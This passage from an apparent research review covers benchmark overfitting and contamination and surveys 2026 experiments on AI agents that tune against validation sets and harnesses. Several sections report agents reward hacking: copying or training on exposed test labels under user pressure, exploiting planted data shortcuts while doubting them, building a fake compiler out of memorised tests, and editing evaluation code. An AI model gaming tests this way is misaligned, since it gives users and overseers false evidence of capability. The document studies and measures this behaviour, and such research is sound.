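Overfitting usually inflates some agents' scores more than others', because some developers tune harder. Suppose one agent has a true success rate of 63% and another has 60%, but months of tuning have added 8 points to the second agent's score on the old tasks. The second agent then leads 68% to 63% on the old tasks but trails 60% to 63% on equally hard new ones. A reversal like this suggests that something specific to one system inflated its old score.

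Neither sign is conclusive. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation might account for a similar drop in all their models' scores, which would leave the order intact. Near the top of the scale, harder tasks alone produce a slope above 1, which could hide a point or two of overfitting among the newest models. When many systems have nearly equal scores, chance alone will change their order.

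### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle entrants submit predictions for a whole test set but see their score on only the public part of it. The private part determines the winners after the deadline. Kaggle normally assigns test items to the two parts at random, so the private items should be no harder than the public ones. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

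In the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was usually within 2 points in either direction, and it was negative about as often as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps. One did not have a random split. The other four had very little independent test data: one had a public set of 90 items, two had private sets of 100 and 209 items, and one had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people.

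Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst. Of the four largest accuracy competitions, one of which drew 35,247 submissions, two had closely matching public and private scores. The public score was about a point higher than the private score in the third and about a point lower in the fourth.

A finer statistical test did find traces of overfitting. Gaps were larger than a random split would normally produce, most often among the top submissions and least often among each team's first, as one would expect from adaptation to the public score. But similar submissions tend to have similar gaps, which distorts the test. Also, with around 200,000 test items, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. There was probably some mild overfitting with little practical effect.

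These results changed opinions. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, describes the lack of overfitting as deeply surprising. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a newer review of the platform, expresses more concern and concludes that entrants can easily overfit the public leaderboard. However, some of the competitions it plots were chosen for having the largest gaps, so they are weak evidence of how common overfitting is.

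For agents, the size of the tests matters more than this disagreement. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks and SWE-bench Verified has 500, so both are closer in size to the Kaggle outliers than to the competitions that showed little overfitting.

### Arithmetic problems that no model had seen

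With language models, contamination can also inflate old scores. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) therefore created a new version of GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Their version, GSM1k, has 1,205 new problems written by people. The team matched the original's number of solution steps and size of answers, and discarded any problem on which a second person reached a different answer.

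The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse, whatever its size, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also scored substantially lower. A difference in difficulty between the old and new problems would not easily explain such uneven drops.

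Zhang and colleagues also ran several checks on the cause:

- People who had not written any of the problems tried to pick the one new problem out of a group of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on the old set and 4.36 on the new one, so the new problems were no harder for people.
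- Two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, had learned only from text that predates GSM8k. They did about equally well on both sets. Both are weak at arithmetic, which makes this a coarse check.
- Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8k test problems tended to have larger gaps (a squared rank correlation of 0.36). This suggests that some had partly memorised the test.

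The human checks, the older models and the uneven drops are together good evidence that contamination inflated some scores. The human checks alone would not be enough, since the CIFAR-10 experiment found images that were harder for models but not for people. The correlation still leaves most of the variation unexplained, and choosing between model versions by their GSM8k scores could account for part of it.

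A small gap does not prove that a model never saw the test. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company protected only its largest model from contamination. They think it more likely that a strong model can solve new problems of this kind whether or not it has memorised the old ones. Phi-2 had a large gap, scoring 6 points lower on the new problems, but it still solved more than half of them, so it had not only memorised answers.

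### Public and private code on SWE-bench Pro

For coding agents, the most informative comparison comes from SWE-bench Pro, in which an agent must fix a bug or add a feature in a real codebase. Its predecessor, SWE-bench Verified, lost OpenAI's support in February 2026, partly over the contamination described in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, divided 1,865 tasks into three sets:

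- a public set of 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects
- a held-out set of 858 tasks from 12 other open-source projects, with the tasks kept private
- a commercial set of 276 tasks from 18 codebases that belong to startups and have never been public

The table compares public and commercial scores from 2025 and 2026. The 2025 scores come from Deng and colleagues. The 2026 public scores come from *SWE-Bench Pro*, the leaderboard run by the benchmark's owner, Scale Labs. The 2026 commercial scores come from a copy of Scale's private leaderboard that Morph, which sells access to coding models, made in September 2026.

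| Model | Date | Public set | Commercial set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 2025 | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 2025 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 2026 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
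| GPT-5.4 (xHigh) | 2026 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 2026 | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

Every model does worse on the commercial code. The 2025 gaps were measured at launch, before anyone could tune against these tasks, so tuning cannot explain them. Harder commercial codebases could explain them, and so could contamination, because the open-source projects may have been in the models' training data. Deng and colleagues chose open-source projects whose licences discourage commercial reuse, which reduces the risk of contamination but does not remove it.

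If developers had since tuned their models to the public tasks, the gap should have grown. On the scale of the difficulty model above (the quantity inside Φ), the average gap was 0.26 in both 2025 and 2026, even though public scores more than doubled. The average gap did grow in percentage points, from 6.1 to 10.2, but that comparison is misleading because the same difference in difficulty lowers a score by more points at 60% than at 15%.

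This is mild evidence against heavy tuning to the public set. The two groups contain different models in different harnesses, and the 2026 commercial scores have margins of about 6 points either way, so a few points of tuning could go undetected. The ranking changed somewhat, with GPT-5.4 leading Claude Opus 4.6 by 7.2 points on public code but trailing it by 3.7 on commercial code. That swing is a little over two standard errors if the four scores are independent, but it is the largest among the six possible pairs of models, so chance remains a plausible explanation.

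Run settings can produce much larger gaps than these. In Morph's table, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 42.7% on public code and 9.1% on commercial code, an apparent drop of 33.6 points. But the public run allowed up to 250 turns with no cost limit, while the original paper generally limited runs to 50 turns. With a 50-turn limit, the model scored 17.6% on the public set, so about three quarters of the apparent drop comes from the settings.

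Scale's runs also use a standard harness, so they cannot reveal tuning in developers' own harnesses, which produced many of the highest public scores. OpenAI reports that frontier models' pass rate on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and Morph lists a developer-reported 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. That model is not on either of Scale's boards, so there is no commercial score to compare with its public one.

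The held-out set, which Deng and colleagues reserved for detecting overfitting, would allow a cleaner test. Its tasks come from the same kind of open-source project as the public ones, so difficulty and contamination should be similar. Scale Labs has said it will not publish the held-out results on its public leaderboards. Deng and colleagues also found that every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks from some projects, while some models solved more than 50% from others. With only 11 projects in one set and 12 in the other, a gap of several points could therefore arise by chance from which projects each set contains.

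### ARC-AGI and the wear on private sets

A private test set also becomes less reliable if people keep learning their scores on it. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that require working out an unstated rule. By 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged a risk of overfitting, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), which discusses how to run machine learning competitions.

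The second version of the test has two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisers use a "semi-private" set for the running leaderboard and a fully private one for final scores. The semi-private tasks could leak because they pass through the servers of commercial model providers. The organisers report record scores only on the hidden sets.

ARC-AGI-3, which puts an agent into small game worlds without instructions, has 25 public worlds, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*, the organisers do not accept public scores as a measure of progress because developers can tune systems against the public worlds. Agno, which makes agent software, reports about 96% on the public worlds for an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, slightly above its human baseline of 95.4%. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on the harder, non-public games,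 according to a comment thread at the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

Those two figures don't measure overfitting, because the second has only an informal source, the harnesses differ, and Agno notes that the private worlds are harder and of a different kind. Agno's harness may also help on private worlds, or it may suit only the 25 public ones. To find out, someone would have to run it on the private worlds and run a plain harness on both sets.

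### Dated tasks and new benchmarks

A benchmark can keep adding new, dated tasks instead of keeping its tasks hidden. LiveCodeBench does this for programming problems (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*), and SWE-rebench does so for coding agents, using recent GitHub issues. An evaluator can then compare a model's success on tasks dated before and after its training data ends.

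A drop in a model's scores after its training data ends might still mean that newer tasks are harder. Comparing two models with different training cutoffs helps distinguish this from contamination. Suppose one model's training data ends in June and another's in December. If tasks became harder in July, both models should score lower from July onwards. If contamination is responsible, the first model's scores should drop in July and the second's in January. The method is less good at separating contamination from tuning, since developers usually finish tuning a model soon after its training data ends.

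Evaluators can also divide an old test by how likely a model is to have seen each task. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that did this for two older coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP. It found score gaps of 32 to 62.5% between the problems most similar to the training data and those least similar. Memorisation may not explain the whole gap, because problems with many near-copies on the web may also be easier. Anthropic has screened its own results for memorisation. According to a footnote to the Claude Opus 4.7 release, quoted by Ganhotra, the screens flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench.

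New benchmarks increasingly include private tasks. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) has agents build complete web products over many feature requests, and eight of its 17 products are public. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) has 100 software tasks, 24 of them public and 76 held back to limit contamination. Sets this small can detect only severe overfitting. If each task were scored as pass or fail and an agent passed 67%, roughly the leading score in Pigott's results, the standard error of the difference between its scores on the 24 public and 76 private tasks would be about 11 points. Pigott gives partial credit, which should reduce the error somewhat. Averaging the gap over many agents would remove only part of the error, because they all face the same 24 public tasks.

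New benchmarks are also poor substitutes for rebuilt ones. Pigott picked the final 100 tasks for their difficulty to current frontier models, so a model may score lower on them than on SWE-bench Pro simply because they are harder.

### Telling the causes apart

Tuning on the old test, contamination and harder new tasks can all produce the same gap between one system's scores on the old and fresh tests. These explanations predict different results when another system, date or harness is added to the comparison.

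| Possible cause | Extra comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Harder new tasks | Run systems that predate the old test, or measure the gap on the day a benchmark comes out | The gap is already there |
| Contamination | Run models with different training cutoffs on dated tasks | The fall in scores moves with the cutoff |
| Tuning of the model | Follow the gap across successive versions, with the same harness and settings | The gap grows beyond what difficulty predicts |
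| Tuning of the harness | Run one model in a plain and a tuned harness, on old and new tasks | The tuned harness gains more on the old tasks |

The last comparison matters most for agents, because developers can change a harness many times a day without retraining the model. Suppose a model scores 50% on public tasks and 42% on private ones in a plain harness, and 62% and 46% in a tuned one. The 8-point gap before tuning reflects difficulty, contamination or both. Tuning widened the gap to 16 points by adding 12 points on the public tasks but only 4 on the private ones, so about 8 points of the improvement did not carry over.

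## Experiments: AI research agents that tune against a validation set

Experimenters can watch AI research agents tune as it happens, whereas researchers who remeasure a system look for signs of tuning afterward, usually with no record of how the system was developed. The agent gets a dataset and a metric, writes code that trains a model, sees a score and revises the code, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. The experimenter can save every version, score each one on hidden data, and repeat the experiment with a fresh agent. If the examples are split randomly into visible and hidden sets, as on Kaggle, a consistent gap between the scores on the two sets can't be explained by one set being harder.

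In most of these experiments, the agent tunes a model or program for one task rather than its own harness. The next section covers harness tuning.

### Explorers and reproducers

To test their idea that successful strategies are short, Bertran and colleagues chose eight tasks, including predicting income from census data, classifying images and training a small language model. Each had a training set, a validation set and a hidden holdout set. The validation sets contained 5,000 to 50,000 examples, or 5 million tokens for the language model.

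1. An "explorer" agent, Claude Opus running in the Claude Code harness, edits a training script, trains a model and submits it for a validation score. The validation examples are not in its workspace. Its instructions are neutral: "Try a range of approaches. Let the metric decide."
2. Whenever the score reaches a new best, the experimenters save a checkpoint.
3. A "compressor" agent reads the explorer's logs and best code, and describes the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens.
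4. A "reproducer" agent with no memory of the search gets this description and the training data. It writes its own code and trains a model, with no validation scores to guide it.
5. The experimenters compare the two models.

One 63-token description, for CIFAR-10, named a type of neural network, the sizes of its layers, a learning rate and a few other settings.

The explorer showed no overfitting. Its validation and holdout scores stayed close together on all eight tasks, over runs of up to several hundred rounds. With either 32 or 64 tokens, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The three failures were all on image classification.

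The descriptions carried information, since reproducers given a blank description did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt. On the language-modelling task, performance held up when the description was cut to 16 tokens. It dropped sharply at 8 tokens, when the description no longer included the batch size and some details of the network.

In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best. On all eight tasks, its holdout scores matched or slightly exceeded those of explorers that saw full scores. On the five classification tasks, validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points, which is within the one-bit bound.

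The direct comparison with the holdout set is the strongest part of this evidence. The reproduction test is coarser, because 5% of 94% accuracy is 4.7 points, enough to hide modest overfitting. All the agents were versions of one model, which may have already learned good recipes for famous datasets such as CIFAR-10. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully rule out memorised validation data.

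The validation sets were large, so the result is only limited evidence about smaller agent benchmarks. With 5,000 yes-or-no items and 300 scores, the majority-vote attack described earlier would gain about 8 points, so these agents were far from the worst case. But ordinary selection bias is also small on sets this large. At 80% accuracy, picking the highest-scoring of fifty equally good models with independent errors would add about 1.3 points on 5,000 examples, compared with about 9.5 points on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench.

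### The same agents with the validation data in reach

Bertran and colleagues then tried to cause overfitting. They put the validation examples and labels in the explorer's workspace and told it that its sole objective was to maximise the validation score. On five of the eight tasks they also made the validation set smaller. For CIFAR-10, they cut it from 5,000 images to 200 and deliberately made 10% of the labels wrong, so that memorising the labels would raise the validation score.

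The explorers often overfitted to the validation set. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. They overfitted by training their models on the validation examples, rather than by trial and error. They mixed the examples into the training data, fine-tuned on them afterwards, or switched to them entirely in a second phase.

This advantage disappeared when reproducers worked from a compressed description of each checkpoint, at most 128 tokens long. The experimenters flagged a checkpoint if the reproducer's validation result fell more than 5% short of the explorer's. This test flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and 6 of the other 64.

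Large overfitting is easy to detect, which helps explain the perfect detection rate. Suppose an explorer scores 90% on the validation set and 75% on the holdout set. A reproducer that follows the same strategy without the validation data should score about 75% on both, far enough below 90% for the explorer to be flagged. Some of the six false alarms may have been milder cases of overfitting, since the experimenters counted runs with gaps of up to 10% as honest. The method is still useful because it needs only a second agent and the training data, not a holdout set. It has not been tested on subtle overfitting, where a search gains 2 or 3 points by picking settings that happen to suit the validation set.

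The experiment also cannot show which change mattered, because access and pressure changed together on every task, and the size of the validation set changed on most. Agents still exploited the validation sets on the three tasks that kept them at full size, so exploitation did not require a small set.

### Exposed labels and an insistent user

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, studied a common way of using coding agents, in which the user looks only at the score and keeps asking for a higher one. They began with a small task, predicting income from 600 training examples. The agent could also read a public evaluation file of 200 examples, including the answers, while another 200 examples were private. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each had five runs of up to ten rounds, with a stated target of 95% accuracy. All ten runs used the answers to reach 100% on the public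 examples, while accuracy on the private ones stayed near 81%.

Their benchmark, AgentPressureBench, extends this to 34 tasks from Kaggle competitions, covering tables, text and images. After each round, a simulated user reports the public score and demands a better one, for up to 30 rounds. Thirteen agents each attempted every task three times, for a total of 1,326 runs. A smaller model flagged rounds, and GPT-5.4 then judged the code from those rounds. A run counted as exploitative if any round used the public answers as a shortcut.

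By this measure 403 runs, or 30%, were exploitative. (The paper's conclusion gives 462, but its rates for each model family fit the lower figure.) Exploitation occurred in every task and with 12 of the 13 agents. In about half of the exploitative rounds the code copied the answers into its predictions, and in nearly half it trained on them; some rounds did both. GPT models mostly copied the answers, while Claude models more often trained on them. Training on the public answers makes the public score meaningless, but it doesn't necessarily make the model worse, because it adds real examples to the training data.

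More capable agents exploited more often. Chen and colleagues compared the agents' ranking by best private score with how often they exploited. The rank correlation was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after 30. These correlations are based on only 13 models from four families, and related models are not independent observations. The Llama models and DeepSeek R1, which rarely exploited, may also differ from the rest in ways other than capability.

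Four people labelled 216 rounds to check the judge, GPT-5.4. When a clear majority of them agreed on a label, GPT-5.4 gave the same label 92% of the time. It missed 15 cases of exploitation and wrongly flagged two, so the true rate of exploitation is probably somewhat higher than its labels indicate.

Further experiments changed one part of the prompt at a time, running four agents on three tasks for a total of 12 runs per setting. By round five, 25% of runs with a polite user had exploited the answers, compared with 75% with the demanding user from the main experiment and 42% with an abusive user, so exploitation did not simply grow with hostility. The standard prompt told agents that the public file contained labels but did not forbid using them, and all 12 runs eventually exploited them. When the prompt asked agents to treat the labels as a held-out test, nine runs exploited them. When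 it explicitly forbade using them for training, tuning or prediction, one run did.

With 12 runs per setting, the rates are rough, but the difference between 12 and one is too large to be luck. It also raises the possibility that some agents behind the main result treated the labels as fair to use because nobody had said otherwise.

### Shortcuts planted in the data

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) tempted agents with artificial tables of numbers that contain a known shortcut, which works on the public test but fails on a held-out set. The benchmark has three kinds of task.

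- **Repeated sources.** Many rows come from the same source, such as one user or device. The value to predict is y = βᵀx + b + noise, where x is the row's features and b is an offset peculiar to the source. The same sources appear in the training and public data, so an agent can estimate b by averaging a source's training values. The held-out set has new sources, and only the βᵀx part carries over.
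- **Near-duplicates.** Each public test row has near-copies in the training set with the same target value. An agent can look up the copy instead of learning the general pattern. The held-out rows have no copies.
- **No signal.** The labels are coin flips. No honest method can beat 50% in the long run, so any real gain on the public test comes from fitting its particular labels.

Seven agents each had 180 runs, spread over three table sizes and two versions of the instructions. Two judging models classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%. Many of the Kimi runs recorded no experiments, which partly explains its low rate. By task, the rates were 82.5% for repeated sources, 72.5% for near-duplicates and 16.3% for coin flips.

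The held-out scores show that the flagged gains were not real. On the two prediction tasks, the median error was 1.005 higher on held-out data in flagged runs and 0.012 higher in the other runs. The judges saw the held-out scores before deciding which runs to flag, so these scores do not independently confirm their decisions.

"Reward hacking" is a debatable name for some of these runs. If a table labels each row's source and the same sources appear in the test, averaging by source is ordinary statistics. Half the runs had no warning that the final test would be different, and the judges were told to count a solution as reward hacking even when ordinary optimisation produced the gap. The other half are better evidence that the agents disregarded instructions. Their prompt warned against leakage, duplicates and overlapping sources, but the reward-hacking rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

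The explicit ban in AgentPressureBench succeeded almost completely, but it required something different from the BaitBench warning. "Do not use these labels" rules out an action that an agent can easily recognise. To follow the BaitBench warning, an agent has to notice that a useful pattern in the training data is an artefact, and then accept a worse public score. Prasad and colleagues found that most agents did notice. In 35% of its runs that both judges flagged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned the shortcut's validity and submitted the solution anyway.

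### Visible tests, hidden tests and editable graders

For agents that write ordinary software, the visible test is usually a suite of programs that check the code. *SpecBench* has 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. For each task, the agent gets a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each covering one feature. An average of 93 hidden tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests might check table joins and row grouping separately, while a hidden test uses both in one query. A reference program passes both suites, and the specification covers every combination.

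All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. With Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden scores was between 43 and 48 points under each of three search strategies. Gaps were larger on bigger programs. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference program has under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. But program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

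One agent cheated by producing a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs. But a gap alone does not show that an agent has gamed the tests. Combining features is harder than implementing them one at a time, so an honest programmer could pass every simple test and still have bugs in how the features interact. The reference program shows that the hidden tests can be passed, but not that they are as easy as the visible ones. This may explain why weaker models had larger gaps in *SpecBench*, while stronger models exploited more in AgentPressureBench. A weaker model leaves more bugs for the hidden tests to catch, but it may be less likely to look for exposed answers or to use them successfully.

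In some workspaces, the agent can change the grader itself. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested agents on three machine learning tasks under four sets of permissions. The agents could edit the evaluation code, read the test data during training, do both, or do neither. Blocking one route did not stop attacks through the other, so a scripted attacker succeeded in every run unless both were blocked.

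Agents without a script tried to change the evaluation code in half of the runs and never read the test data during training. Scoring with a clean copy of the code stopped the edits from affecting the result but increased running time by 25 to 31%. The figure of one half needs caution because the experiment pooled two agent designs in equal numbers, so one design may have edited the file every time and the other never. The figure also counts any edit to the evaluation file as an attempt, whatever its purpose. Both language models, TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, were also small and far behind the best models of 2026.

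### Access, pressure and size

The experiments differ in how much of the test an agent could see, how hard its instructions pushed it, and how large the visible test was.

| Experiment | What the agent could see | Instructions | Size of visible test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues, main | Scores, or one bit per model | Neutral | 5,000–50,000 examples, or 5 million tokens | No visible overfitting |
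| Bertran and colleagues, stress test | All examples and labels | Maximise the score | 200–5,000 examples, or 5 million tokens | Gap above 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints |
| AgentPressureBench | All examples and labels | Repeated demands for a higher score | 15 to about 530,000 examples | 30% of runs exploitative |
| BaitBench | All examples and labels, with direct use of labels forbidden | Keep improving the score until time runs out | 20–20,000 rows | 57% of runs judged reward hacking |
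| *SpecBench* | Visible tests | Pass the tests | 59 tests on average | Gaps of up to 100 points |

Whether agents can read the answers seems to matter most. Many agents used the answers when they could read them, but agents that received only scores or single bits of feedback did not overfit noticeably. An agent can learn little about any single example from a score. Copying answers also works for a test of any size, which is why AgentPressureBench found exploitation even in tasks with hundreds of thousands of public examples.

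Feedback can accidentally reveal the answers. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study in which agents improved a program for processing Quran recitations. In the first version of the study, the report on failed cases included the expected answers. For the second version, the experimenters removed the answers, kept 107 recordings for a final test and told both agents that this test existed. They also recorded their predictions beforehand, including that OpenAI's Codex would show a much larger gap than Claude.

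Pressure has a weaker and less regular effect. In AgentPressureBench, it mainly determined how soon an agent used labels it could already read. In preliminary trials, Prasad and colleagues ran several agents on autoresearch, an open-source project in which an agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model. They told the agents that a funding demonstration depended on the result and set impossible targets, but found no clear cheating. They ran few trials, and attribute the result to autoresearch's detailed instructions and its strict procedure for recording experiments. In another small trial, asking agents to log experiments seemed to stop cheating, which occurred in none of three runs with the request and two of three without it. In BaitBench itself, however, asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference.

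The size of the visible test matters most when an agent has only scores to work with. On the coin-flip task in BaitBench, the best of fifty random attempts would score about 75% with 20 public rows, but less than 51% with 20,000. Across all three tasks, the reward-hacking rate fell from 70.7% for the smallest tables to 47.9% for the largest. The rate did not drop for repeated sources, where averaging works just as well on a large table.

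Noise may also explain earlier reports that research agents overfit during long searches. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from Meta, cites Toledo and colleagues' 2025 study of agents in Kaggle competitions. In that study, choosing the final model by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that difference is selection bias on the test set. The agents also reported their own validation scores, sometimes from buggy code, and different candidates could be scored on different random splits.

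Hambardzumyan and colleagues fixed the splits and moved the scoring to where the agent couldn't access it. They used 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% with hidden labels to guide the search, and the last 10% only to choose the final model. With this setup, the agent's average position on the competition leaderboards rose from the 81.5th percentile after 24 hours to the 83.1st after 72, instead of declining. They conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorised data, had caused the earlier "overfitting". In this report's terms, much of the effect of that noise would count as selection bias.

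How researchers report the gap can blur this distinction further. *FML-bench* (2026), a set of 18 machine learning research tasks, defines two versions of the gap between validation and test improvement, one signed and one absolute. Chance alone makes the average absolute gap positive, so only the signed gap can show that validation scores are systematically too high.

None of these experiments separately varied how much of the test the agent could see, how hard it was pushed to raise its score, and how many items the test had. The most informative experiment still to run would push an agent hard on a test of about 100 items while showing it only its scores. Developers of agent benchmarks often work under similar conditions, although they usually see the failed tasks too.

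### Research agents that improve research agents

When one research agent rewrites another's code, tuning happens at two levels, and each level needs its own unseen data. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, AIDE², built at Weco AI.

1. An inner agent works on a set of research and programming tasks with a fixed budget. It sees a public score for each attempt and returns one solution per task.
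2. The system scores those solutions on private data and averages the results into a grade for the inner agent.
3. An outer agent reads the grades of earlier versions and rewrites the inner agent's code.
4. If the new version gets a higher grade than the best so far, it becomes the version that the outer agent edits next.

The outer loop uses the private data to choose between versions, so that data is a validation set for the finished system. Over eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Keeping the public and private scores separate made a practical difference, because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best on the public score.

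As a final check, Srikanth and colleagues used four outside benchmarks that were not used in the search. Three cover kinds of work that the search included: programming contests (ALE-Bench), Kaggle competitions (MLE-Bench) and machine learning research (*FML-bench*). In the fourth, based on WeatherBench 2, the agent has to improve a physics-based weather model, a task unlike any in the search. The table compares the original agent, the best versions after 47 and 85 rewrites, and an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Higher scores are better, and the margins are one standard error.

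| Benchmark | Original | Version 47 | Version 85 | Human-designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-bench | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

Most of the improvement is clearly real, since version 85 beat the original on all four. Two more rewrites were accepted between versions 47 and 85, each with a higher private grade, but only the result on programming contests clearly improved further, and the other three barely changed. Progress would have looked steadier from the private grade alone.

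One accepted change, included in version 85, stops the scoring script for one task from crashing whenever a single test case fails. The repair was sensible, but it may have raised the private grade without making the agent better at research. The outside benchmarks did not use that script, but all the outside results come from agents found in one search. Two other complete searches accepted only two and four rewrites, and it is unknown how well their agents would do elsewhere.

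A search that rewards high grades might also produce agents that are better at gaming them. To test this, Srikanth and colleagues had the agents speed up small graphics-chip programs, a type of task absent from the search. The agents could see how fast each program ran by itself. The researchers then put the programs into real training code and counted a case as reward hacking if the program crashed or kept less than half of its speedup. The rate fell from 55% (21 of 38 cases) for the original agent to 32% (12 of 38) for version 85, a drop of a little over two standard errors if the cases are independent. The human-designed agent's rate was 39%. As in *SpecBench*, which comes from the same company, some failures may be engineering mistakes, so the drop could reflect better engineering as well as less gaming.

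## Experiments: tuning the harness and testing on held-out tasks

Developers can tune a harness without changing the language model inside it. Researchers have automated this tuning, and in 2026 several groups tested the resulting harnesses on tasks not used in the tuning. On Terminal-Bench, some groups found no average gain and others found gains of 18 points or more.

### The tuning loop

Most methods repeat the same steps.

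1. An agent attempts a set of tasks with the current harness, and the system saves a full record of each attempt.
2. A model called the proposer reads the records and scores, and looks for the causes of failures.
3. The proposer edits the harness's prompts or code.
4. The agent attempts the tasks again with the new version.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the system keeps the version with the best score.

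*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used the coding agent Claude Code to propose harnesses. Claude Code can search a folder containing the code, scores and records of every earlier version. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. In the most demanding setting, Claude Code read a median of 82 files per round.

Lee and colleagues reported results on three kinds of task. On text classification, such as predicting criminal charges from a case description, the tuned harness scored 48.6% on separate test sets, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed harness. On 200 olympiad-level maths problems, one tuned harness raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models that the search had not used. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, their harness outscored every other harness reported for Claude Haiku 4.5.

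The saved records made the search much more effective. On text classification, the best candidate scored 41.3% when the proposer saw only code and scores, and 56.7% when it also saw the records. But the records also contain far more information about the tasks than the scores do, so the search can overfit more easily.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) changed only the prompts. The method divides the training tasks into a feedback set and a selection set. In each round it picks a prompt from a pool, favouring those that do best on many individual selection tasks. It runs this prompt on a few feedback tasks, then a model reads the records and any messages from the grader and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same few tasks, the method scores it on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool. It finally returns the prompt with the highest average score on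 the selection set.

Agrawal and colleagues reported results on six benchmarks: two that require combining facts from several documents (HotpotQA and HoVer), two on mathematics (AIME and LiveBench-Math), one on following instructions (IFBench) and one on protecting private information (PUPA). With the small model Qwen3 8B, GEPA beat a standard reinforcement learning method by 6% on average, using up to 35 times fewer attempts. Each task needs only a few model calls, so these results are weak evidence about agents that work at a computer for many steps.

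### No held-out gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1

In July 2026, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, the University of Washington and elsewhere pointed out in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* that Meta-Harness and two similar methods had taken feedback from the same benchmarks used for their final scores. None of the three had been compared with simple repeated attempts at equal cost.

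The researchers ran their own test with Agentic Harness Engineering, one of the criticised methods, which can rewrite prompts, tools and memory. They switched off a component that looks for harnesses other people have already tuned to the benchmark. The starting harness gave the model only a command line. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, the version with repaired tasks, and split it into 45 training, 10 validation and 34 held-out tasks.

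| Model | Held-out pass@1 before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
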